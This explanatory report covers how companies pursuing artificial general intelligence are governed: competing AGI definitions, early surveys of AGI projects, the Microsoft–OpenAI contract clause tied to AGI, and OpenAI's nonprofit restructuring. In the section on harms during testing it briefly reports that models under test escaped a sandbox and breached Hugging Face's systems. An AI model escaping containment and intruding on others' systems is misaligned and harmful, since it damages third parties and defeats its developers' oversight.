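# Companies that set out to build artificial general intelligence: how they are governed and what policy questions they raise

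## What it means for a company to pursue artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of mental work. Several private companies have made it the stated goal of their research. The best known are OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory. These companies sell products like other software firms, but their pursuit of AGI sets them apart and affects how they raise money, how much they publish, who does their research and when that research can hurt someone.

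Most AI is narrow, meaning that engineers build it for one task or field. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do almost nothing else. Software that reads chest scans is a more modern example. Its developer knows before writing any code what the product must do, who will use it and which mistakes matter, and a regulator can test the finished product against that list. A company that trains a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) wants one system that can do tasks nobody specified in advance. It therefore has no such list, and it learns much of what the system can do only by testing it afterwards.

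### What the goal changes in practice

AGI research needs a lot of money up front, whereas a firm that sells scan-reading software can start small and grow with its sales. In its 2018 Charter, which sets out its mission, OpenAI already expected to need "substantial resources". It later created a new legal entity, OpenAI LP, in particular to raise more capital, as two of its founders, Brockman and Sutskever, explained in *The OpenAI Mission*. The sums have grown a great deal since. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), conceded that it looks weird to be "buying huge amounts of compute while our revenue is relatively small". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that OpenAI used more than 100,000 specialised chips at a site in Texas to train Astra, the model it released in September 2026. Investors who pay for computing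 on that scale, well ahead of the revenue, will usually want a say in what the company does next, which is one reason disputes about AGI companies so often turn into disputes about who controls them.

Companies that pursue AGI tend to become secretive. OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research over time. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public code for 34 of the 72 AGI projects they surveyed in 2020, and they suggested that private companies might be withholding code for business reasons. Outsiders cannot test a model that a company has not released, so they depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them.

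Staffing also differs, because a team that builds a medical product needs people who know medicine, while an AGI company mainly needs researchers who can make models more capable in general. AGI companies increasingly give part of that work to the models. OpenAI predicts in *Built for broad benefit* that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within a few years. According to Fried, Astra was the first model whose training OpenAI supervised with significant help from other models. A company's use of a model in its own work, called internal deployment, therefore matters even if the company never releases the model to customers.

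Perhaps the most important change for policy is that harm can start while a model is still being tested. An AI system that reads medical scans does most of its damage when a doctor relies on a wrong reading. It can do some harm earlier, such as when its developer leaks patients' records, but it cannot break into another company, as a frontier model under test apparently can. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a closed test environment, and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model might be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and it delayed the release for more safety testing. Rules that apply only when a model is sold would not cover the Hugging Face breach, which helps explain why European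 and Californian lawmakers have placed some duties on the developers of the largest models as well as on those who use AI for particular purposes.

### How companies and researchers define AGI

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than any of these companies. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in a 1997 paper. Shane Legg, who now works at Google DeepMind, independently coined it in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. People have since used it to mean quite different things, so what counts as success depends on whose definition one picks.

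OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...", but gives no method for measuring this. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, systems "generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither work nor autonomy.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead sorts systems by generality, the range of tasks they cover, and performance, how well they do those tasks compared with people. A system is "Emerging" if it does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better, "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, and "Expert" at the 90th. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper gives the top two levels as the 99th percentile and better than every human.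 Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so a model's English prose is compared with that of fluent writers of English. To qualify as AGI at a given level, a system must reach that level on most cognitive tasks, but need not reach it on all of them. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI, and they judged that no public system had achieved it at the time. They rated the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging AGI", with competent performance on a few tasks such as short essays and simple coding.

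Morris and colleagues also had two objections to OpenAI's wording. Some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as emotional understanding, may have no clear market price. And a definition based on economic value seems to require that someone put the system to work, which law, ethics or custom might prevent even if the system could do the job. For Morris and colleagues, showing that a system can perform the tasks is enough. This matters for governance because a company could have AGI by their definition internally without the public knowing.

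*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system whose mental skills are at least as broad and as deep as those of a well-educated adult. The paper proposes scoring systems on ten components drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard psychological model of human abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each component is worth 10%, and only a total of 100% counts as AGI, so strength in one component can't make up for weakness in another. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, scored 27%. GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing but zero for storing long-term memories.

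| Definition | Compared with | What counts as success | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | Humans at paid work | Outperforming them at most economically valuable work, with high autonomy | No test given |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Adults who have the skill | At least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks ("Competent AGI") | Not yet achieved |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | A well-educated adult | 100% across ten equally weighted abilities | GPT-4 27%, GPT-5 57% |

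A system could meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose a model does most office work better than the people now paid for it, but cannot remember anything it learned last week unless someone gives it notes. OpenAI could call this AGI under its Charter, but it would not meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues. Conversely, a system might match a well-educated adult on all ten abilities and still perform worse than the specialists who do most of the valuable work. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this distinction by calling their subject human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". Other definitions depend only on money. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, mentions one that requires $100 billion in profit, a figure that featured in OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft.

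Newer measurements are more careful but have not settled the question. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose to test systems on ten mental faculties and compare them with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. They want private test questions, so that a model cannot have seen the answers, and independent checks of the results. They do not set a pass mark. They think existing tests are inadequate, with large gaps for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares families of definitions and finds that the systems tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard, because it requires them to match such an adult across the full range of abilities. The models of late 2026 are considerably stronger, so this result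 is little evidence of how they would perform.

### What the companies said in 2026

The question of what counts as AGI gained practical importance in 2026, when senior people at OpenAI began to talk as if AGI had arrived. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Altman announced the "singularity" in July. The word usually refers to a point at which AI-driven progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. On September 3, as OpenAI released Astra, its president Greg Brockman told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, though he left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He did not formally declare AGI when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was doing so. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Technology columnist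 Siegler, who quotes these remarks in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026), concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

Google DeepMind's leaders were only slightly more reserved. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reported that in September the company described AGI as close and opened an institute to study what comes after it. In October its co-founder Demis Hassabis predicted AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, notes that this narrowed his earlier forecast and that by AGI he meant human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) traces the forecast to an interview in *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* and gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029.

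OpenAI's written definition of AGI is more demanding than Google DeepMind's. Morris and colleagues placed OpenAI's threshold at their fourth level, which they now call "Exceptional AGI", two steps above "Competent". Yet OpenAI's president, Brockman, thought AGI was here, while Google DeepMind's co-founder, Hassabis, thought it was not. Brockman may have had a looser standard in mind than the Charter's, or Hassabis a stricter one than his colleagues'. Outsiders don't learn much from a statement that a company has or has not reached AGI unless it comes with a test.

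Both companies are also aiming past AGI. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, discusses artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly a system more capable than a large organisation of people. It considers four ways to get there: making AGI systems bigger, finding new technical approaches, combining many AI agents into collectives, and having AI improve itself. The researchers doubt that AGI would change society all at once and think a series of changes may be more likely. Altman warned in April that a handful of companies might end up controlling superintelligence, and wrote that OpenAI would prefer power to be spread more widely. If the researchers and Altman are right about where the work is heading, AGI would not be a natural stopping point for the companies or for anyone trying to regulate them.

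How a company defines AGI can also affect its promises. In its Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned", safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would have had to judge for itself whether a rival qualified and whether the system the rival was close to building was AGI. Altman's 2026 principles do not include this commitment. He expects instead that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

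### Who was working on AGI in 2017 and 2020

Before a few companies came to dominate the subject, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, tried twice to list every AGI project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the survey in 2020 and found 72, in 37 countries.

Both surveys used only public information. The researchers went through the field's journal and conference proceedings, earlier technical surveys and keyword search results, and added projects they already knew about. In 2020 they also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. They classified each project by seven attributes: the type of institution, whether it published its code, any military connections,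 the countries involved, its stated goals for its AGI, how much it engaged with safety, and its size.

The 2020 survey searched more widely, so its project count is hard to compare with the 2017 count. Of the 39 projects new to the 2020 survey, 24 had already been active in 2017, but Baum had not found them. Fitzgerald and colleagues therefore revised the 2017 figures.

| Projects based at least partly in | 2017, as first found | 2017, as revised in 2020 | 2020 |
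|---|---|---|---|
| Private corporations | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Public corporations (with publicly traded shares) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Universities and other academic institutions | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Nonprofits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Governments | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| All projects | 45 | 70 | 72 |

The columns add up to slightly more than the totals because a few projects had two types of host. According to the revised figures, the number of private companies rose from 32 to 39 in three years, while the number of academic projects fell from 21 to 15. Comparing only the first and last columns would wrongly suggest that the number of private companies had more than tripled. By 2020, private and public corporations together hosted 45 of the 72 projects (about 63%), and academic institutions hosted 15 (about 21%). Most projects did no visible work on safety. Nine had identifiable military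 connections, mostly through funding for basic research.

These surveys are now out of date. They counted every project once, although the largest had over 100 times as many staff as the smallest, and they classed a project with about 50 full-time people as "large". They left out work on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, unless the team explicitly said it was trying to build AGI, because there was too much of it to survey. Fitzgerald and colleagues wrote that AGI might come from any place with enough talent and "modest computing resources", which is hard to reconcile with a training run on more than 100,000 chips. Small groups can still do research, but few organisations can pay for a run of that size. Fried listed Anthropic, Meta and Google as the other developers that had updated their leading models in the week of Astra's release. The surveys' main advice, that the growing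 role of companies made corporate governance an urgent topic for AGI policy, has held up better than their list of projects.

### The legal forms

A company's legal form determines whom its directors must serve and who can sue them. Four arrangements recur among AGI companies.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus to private owners. Its directors must pursue the purpose in its founding documents. In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can sue if directors neglect that purpose. An ordinary corporation's shareholders elect its directors and expect a return. The directors may spend money on safety or good works, but they must normally be able to connect that spending to the long-run interests of the company and its shareholders.

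Either type of commercial company, ordinary or public benefit, can issue shares with unequal votes. Suppose the founders own 20 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 80 shares carry one vote each. The founders own a fifth of the company but cast 200 of the 280 votes, or about 71%. Other investors can sell their shares or complain, but they cannot outvote the founders when electing directors.

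OpenAI's commercial company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the specific public benefit that the company names in its certificate of incorporation. The law allows directors to put safety ahead of profit, but does not require them to do so in any particular case, because it does not say how much weight each interest should get.

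Enforcement is weak by design. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. A director's decision meets the legal standard if it was informed, disinterested and not so bad that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require publication.

Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue over a public benefit corporation's failure to balance competing interests. According to Practical Law's *Public Benefit Corporations (DE)* (2020), the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company trades on a national stock exchange, either 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. If the company is worth $100 billion and is not listed on an exchange, a suit requires a stake of around $2 billion, which few holders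 other than founders and major investors are likely to have. After a listing, $2 million would be enough. In either case, a person harmed by one of the company's models who owned no shares could not bring this kind of suit and would have to rely on other law or on public officials.

### Five questions

Legal form is only a starting point, since a contract, a dominant investor or a government order can matter as much as the certificate of incorporation. For any AGI company, and for any incident or law that involves one, five questions are worth asking:

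1. **Who decides?** The board usually has the formal power, though in practice a founder or chief executive may make the choice to train, test or release a model.
2. **Who can overrule them?** A nonprofit parent, a trust, shareholders, a court or a government might be able to, and some of these can act only after the fact.
3. **What can outsiders see?** Much of the relevant work happens before release, where the company controls most of the evidence.
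4. **Who bears the harm?** It may fall on people who never bought the product and have no contract with the company.
5. **Who receives the gains?** Investors and employees have defined claims on a company's value, whereas "all of humanity", the beneficiary OpenAI names in its mission, has no shares.

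## The Microsoft and OpenAI contract that depended on reaching AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, on terms that would change if OpenAI built AGI. The companies rewrote those terms in 2023 and again in 2025, then dropped them in April 2026. For nearly seven years, the two companies had opposite financial interests in what counted as AGI.

### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

In 2019 OpenAI needed money for computing but did not want to become a product company to earn it. When it announced Microsoft's $1 billion investment, OpenAI (2019) said it would instead "license some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. But VentureBeat quotes OpenAI as saying that its nonprofit board would determine when the company had attained AGI, and that an AGI system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".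 IP, or intellectual property, here mainly means models, code and research methods.

The contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, the 36-page agreement defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI's 2019 announcement had set a different and probably higher bar, a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert and master more fields than any one person.

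If the board declared AGI, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's most valuable technology. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to hope it never did. Neither incentive was strong at first, because AGI seemed remote and OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing. OpenAI could also withhold technology without declaring AGI. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, quotes Brockman as saying that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

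Microsoft had its own protection, which did not depend on AGI. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, reports that major decisions at OpenAI's commercial arm needed approval from its outside investors, whose votes were weighted by how much they had invested. Microsoft had supplied 85% of that money, so it could block any change to the company's structure, a power that became important in 2025.

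### 2023: the $100 billion test

In January 2023 Microsoft invested another $10 billion in OpenAI, and the companies reportedly added a financial test for AGI. They did not publish the agreement, so its terms are known only from press reports. According to a December 2024 report by The Information, a technology news site, the agreement said OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum total profits that its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*).

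This definition made some commercial sense, though it sounds like a strange way to define intelligence. At the time, OpenAI capped what each investor could earn, and any profit above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A system that could generate the full capped amount could in principle earn enough to pay Microsoft everything it was owed, so losing its rights then would cost Microsoft much less than losing them earlier. But the caps were very high. In 2019, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, doubted that OpenAI's cap was "terribly constraining", since it was larger than the value of 90% of public companies.

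The Decoder reports that the contract called the new standard "Sufficient AGI" and that Microsoft's own maximum was $92 billion at the time. Under the reported terms, OpenAI's board would decide whether a system met the standard, but Microsoft had to approve the method. The system only had to be capable of earning the money, not to have earned it already.

Accounts differ on how the new test fitted with the old one. The Decoder describes "Sufficient AGI" as an expansion of the original clause. An earlier Decoder article, *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, suggests that a system had to pass both tests, outperforming people at most commercially valuable work and generating the returns. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration. These accounts would be consistent if Microsoft's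 approval covered only the profit test, leaving the board free to declare AGI under the original wording.

Either way, the incentives had grown stronger. OpenAI could gain a lot by declaring AGI early, or just by threatening to. Microsoft could resist by rejecting any optimistic method of forecasting profits. It also had more to lose than before. The contract reportedly barred it from developing its own AGI until 2030, so a declaration could have left it without access to OpenAI's AGI or the right to build its own.

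### October 2025: a panel checks the declaration

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation. A large financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on this change, which Microsoft could block. On October 28 the two companies announced an agreement that gave Microsoft better protection against a declaration of AGI. OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would now verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners.

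The table shows what depended on the panel under this agreement, and what replaced those terms in April 2026.

| Term | October 2025 deal, before verified AGI | October 2025 deal, after verified AGI | April 2026 deal, with or without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive | Continues through 2032 and covers AGI, but no longer exclusive | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
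| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Continue until 2030 at the latest | End | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, reportedly about 20% of revenue | Continue | End | Continue through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service | Azure's exclusivity ends | Through any cloud service |

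OpenAI still had good reason to declare AGI early. Its revenue was more than $20 billion in 2025, so Microsoft's 20% share came to roughly $4 billion a year, and a verified declaration would have ended those payments. Microsoft still had reason to want a late declaration or none, but it no longer risked losing the models. It also owned about 27% of OpenAI's commercial company, a stake then worth around $135 billion, so it would recover part of any loss as a shareholder.

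The two chief executives' public remarks suited their companies' interests, although both men may have been sincere. Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had dismissed claims to have reached AGI as "senseless benchmark hacking". He preferred 10% growth in the world economy as a benchmark, which Reuters called improbable.

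It is unclear how a panel would have chosen between these views. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* pointed out that the companies had not explained how the panel would work or which definition it would use. The same deal also undermined the profit test by removing the caps on Microsoft's returns, which left no maximum profit to measure a system against. In a joint statement in February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed, but they did not say what the definition was.

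### One system, three answers

Suppose OpenAI builds a system that does most paid desk work better than the people who now do it, and earns $20 billion in profit in its first year. Whether the system counts as AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft depends on which version of the contract applies and how someone interprets it.

| Test | The system passes if | The system fails if | Who chooses |
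|---|---|---|---|
| Charter wording (2019) | Desk jobs make up most "economically valuable work" | Nursing, building and other physical work count too, or people must supervise the system closely | OpenAI's board |
| Profit test (2023) | A forecast of future profits counts | Only profits already earned count | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approves |
| Expert panel (2025) | The panel applies the Charter wording generously | The panel also requires about $100 billion in profits | The panel, under an unpublished definition |

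The board could reasonably have declared this system to be AGI under the 2019 contract. It is harder to say whether the system met the profit test. It has earned only $20 billion, but at the same rate it would reach $100 billion in five years, and the test depended only on what the system could earn. Microsoft might have replied that nobody can count on five years of steady profits in an industry where competitors catch up quickly.

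The profit target may also have risen each year. Nadella, testifying in the Musk trial, confirmed the figures in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board. GeekWire reports that the memo projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion, and that a footnote showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025. If the AGI test used the same rising figure, the target would have increased by about $18 billion in the first year, $22 billion in the second and $26 billion in the third. From the second year on, it would have risen faster than our system's profits, so the system would never have reached it, even though it had taken over most office work.

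The panel's independent experts would have had less reason than either company to favour one answer. But because the definition is vague, they would still have had to decide whether physical work counts and whether profits matter.

### April 2026: the companies drop the clause

OpenAI (2026) announced the amended agreement on April 27, explaining in general terms that the companies wanted to simplify their partnership and gain "flexibility", "certainty" and greater predictability as they built AI systems at scale. The announcement did not mention AGI, and said only that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

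Commentators took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone. Willison added the caveat "as far as I can tell" and noted that The Verge, a technology news site, agreed. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication by analysts who follow the company, interpreted the phrase the same way.

A dispute over cloud services seems to have been the immediate cause of the new deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* cites a report by The Information that OpenAI planned to sell its products through Amazon Web Services, and that Microsoft feared this would breach their contract. The plan had major financial backing, since Amazon intended to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Under the October terms, OpenAI could have escaped Azure's exclusivity by declaring AGI and persuading the panel. Instead, it negotiated the right to use other clouds without having to prove that it had reached AGI.

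In return, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue even if AGI were declared. Microsoft also no longer has to pay OpenAI 20% of what it earns by selling OpenAI's models through Azure. But it gave up its exclusive licence and accepted a limit, reported by The Information as $38 billion, on what OpenAI will pay. If OpenAI pays 20% of its revenue, it would reach that limit after about another $190 billion in revenue.

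If OpenAI declared AGI now, it would gain nothing from Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose nothing. This helps explain why Brockman could speak so freely about AGI in September. A year earlier, his remarks would have made people wonder whether OpenAI was about to declare AGI formally. But his comment that no contract depended on the term any more is a little surprising, because Reuters had cited a report by The Information that part of Amazon's investment could depend on OpenAI either going public or achieving AGI. Perhaps that condition had lapsed by September, or Brockman was thinking only of Microsoft.

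### Can AGI work as a legal trigger?

This history may suggest that AGI is too vague to have legal consequences. Reuters made a similar argument before the companies dropped the clause, comparing it with contracts in other industries. Catastrophe bonds pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Early versions had unclear terms, and after a 2008 hurricane a reinsurer and its bondholders fought for five years over what the bonds covered. Newer bonds use triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place. When one drug company buys another, part of the price may depend on whether the US Food and Drug Administration approves a drug by a certain date.

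The April amendment fits this pattern, since the companies replaced an event they could not define with two dates and a sum of money. But it is fairly weak evidence about AGI clauses in general. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI never formally declared that it had reached AGI, so no panel or court had to apply the definition. The companies also had a pressing commercial reason to renegotiate, and they might have dropped even a clear clause if it had blocked the Amazon deal.

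Whether a drug is safe and effective is also a hard question, and experts can disagree on it. Approval works as a trigger because an established body decides the question by a known procedure, and both companies agree in advance to accept the decision. OpenAI and Microsoft could have tried something similar by naming a set of tests, a pass mark and an organisation to run them. Their panel was a step in that direction, but without a published standard it is hard to say how large a step.

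The case shows that a vague trigger is dangerous when one party can announce the event and profit from doing so. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft rewarded it for saying that it had built AGI, whereas a statute that imposed extra duties on any company that had built AGI would give the company a reason to deny it. Since the company would hold most of the evidence, regulators would need the power to demand test results and inspect systems that are not yet on sale. A legislature, unlike Microsoft on its own, can grant that power, let courts review the regulator's decisions and change the definition later without the company's consent.

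A law can also avoid the word AGI by setting limits on amounts of computing, which engineers can measure. The October 2025 agreement set such limits for models Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology to develop its own AGI. The limits would apply until someone declared AGI. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As developers learn to get the same performance from less computing, a limit that once covered only the most capable systems can start to miss some of them.

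## OpenAI: a charity in control of a commercial company

The board that could declare AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft belonged to a charity. OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015, and a nonprofit has controlled the organisation ever since. The nonprofit's power over the commercial company has changed considerably, most recently in October 2025, when the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated the terms on which it stays in control.

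### A nonprofit with a business underneath it

OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. It began as a nonprofit that relied on backers such as Elon Musk, who put in $38 million. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit, and investors got no say in who sat on the nonprofit's board.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that campaigns to keep OpenAI to its charitable purpose, describes the nonprofit's power in those years as management-level control. The directors could decide what the business did from day to day and dismiss the chief executive, and they owed their duty to the mission. If investors wanted to sell a product that the directors thought dangerous, the directors could refuse, and the investors could not vote them out.

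### November 2023: the board dismisses Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" in his communications with it. The board did not need permission from Microsoft, other investors or the staff, and the dismissal took effect immediately. Four days later Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

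Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, attributes the reversal to a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. The threat was serious because the directors would have been left in charge of a company that could no longer do its work. The board had legal control of the models and the brand, but the researchers who knew how to build the next model could leave at any time, and Microsoft supplied most of the outside money and much of the computing.

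The directors could legally have accepted that outcome, because a charity's directors don't have to preserve the value of its business if they honestly believe that the mission requires something else. But the organisation would have fallen apart, and much the same research would probably have continued at Microsoft under the man they had just dismissed, with no nonprofit above him.

An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal. Stokel-Walker adds that people still dispute exactly what happened. If the review is right, the board was not trying to stop a dangerous model in 2023. The episode is still evidence of how much power the board had in practice, because employees and investors could have put the same pressure on a board that acted for safety reasons. However, fewer employees might have sided with Altman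 if the directors had shown them evidence of a danger.

### The plan to end nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which a public benefit corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff to pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have owned shares in the company but had no more control over it than any other minority shareholder.

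Microsoft had commercial power to block a restructuring and could trade that power away, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California had to be persuaded on other grounds. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's intended beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general had a say because the nonprofit held assets in the state. Either could have gone to court to stop the nonprofit from giving up control of its most valuable asset on poor terms.

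Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review on October 9, 2024, before OpenAI had published its proposal. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In 2025, after what the department calls "engagement and prompting" by both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The attorneys general then spent months negotiating what control would mean.

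OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. Taylor (2025), the chair of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the company had made several changes after talking to the attorneys general and that these changes had made it better. He stressed that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit". Not For Private Gain thought the result was much better than the December 2024 proposal, but "a significant downgrade" from the earlier structure. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

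| | 2019 to October 2025 | Proposal of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Manages it | That of a minority shareholder | Appoints and can remove directors, and can block decisions on safety and security |
| Where the mission comes before profit | In all decisions | Nowhere | In decisions on safety and security |
| Attorneys general's oversight | Through the nonprofit's control of the business | Almost none | Through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the conditions of 2025 |
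| Nonprofit's right to govern AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No separate right |

OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern (last row), which left open the possibility that OpenAI would never sell it. Today the Foundation would have the same powers over AGI as over any other product.

### What the attorneys general obtained

California's attorney general and OpenAI set out their terms in a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025), and Delaware's attorney general announced very similar terms. In return, the two offices agreed not to object to the restructuring. California courts can settle disputes over the memorandum, and neither party can end it alone.

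The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds them, it alone can appoint directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, to sell material assets or, with narrow exceptions, to create other shares that vote on directors.

Not For Private Gain found in the company's filings that shareholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, though shareholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. After the restructuring, the Foundation owned about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. If every share carries one vote and the Foundation objects, holders of roughly 90% of the remaining shares would have to vote for removal, which is impossible without Microsoft. The Foundation would then choose the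 replacement. Still, the other shareholders can now remove a director without the Foundation's agreement, which they could not do before.

The most unusual term in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation requires directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and expressly forbids them to consider shareholders' financial interests. Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance those interests with others.

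Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion in its first three months, but testers think it could help someone break into hospital networks. Under the ordinary rule the directors could weigh the revenue against the danger to patients, but under OpenAI's rule they have to ignore it. They could still argue that releasing the model serves the mission, perhaps because hospitals could use it to find their own weak points, or because a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead. A mission as broad as benefiting humanity allows many such arguments, and an outsider could rarely tell whether a director who made them was also considering the revenue.

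The rule also applies only to "safety and security", and OpenAI has not publicly defined the limits of that term. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not expressly covering lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can conflict with its mission just as strongly.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is responsible for using these powers. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys its models, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend its meetings and receives whatever safety information the company's directors receive.

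The remaining terms are meant to help the attorneys general monitor OpenAI. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a reduction of its own Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. During that time the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum does not give the office a veto, so an attorney general who objected would have to persuade OpenAI or go to court. Senior people at the company must be available to meet the office every quarter. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

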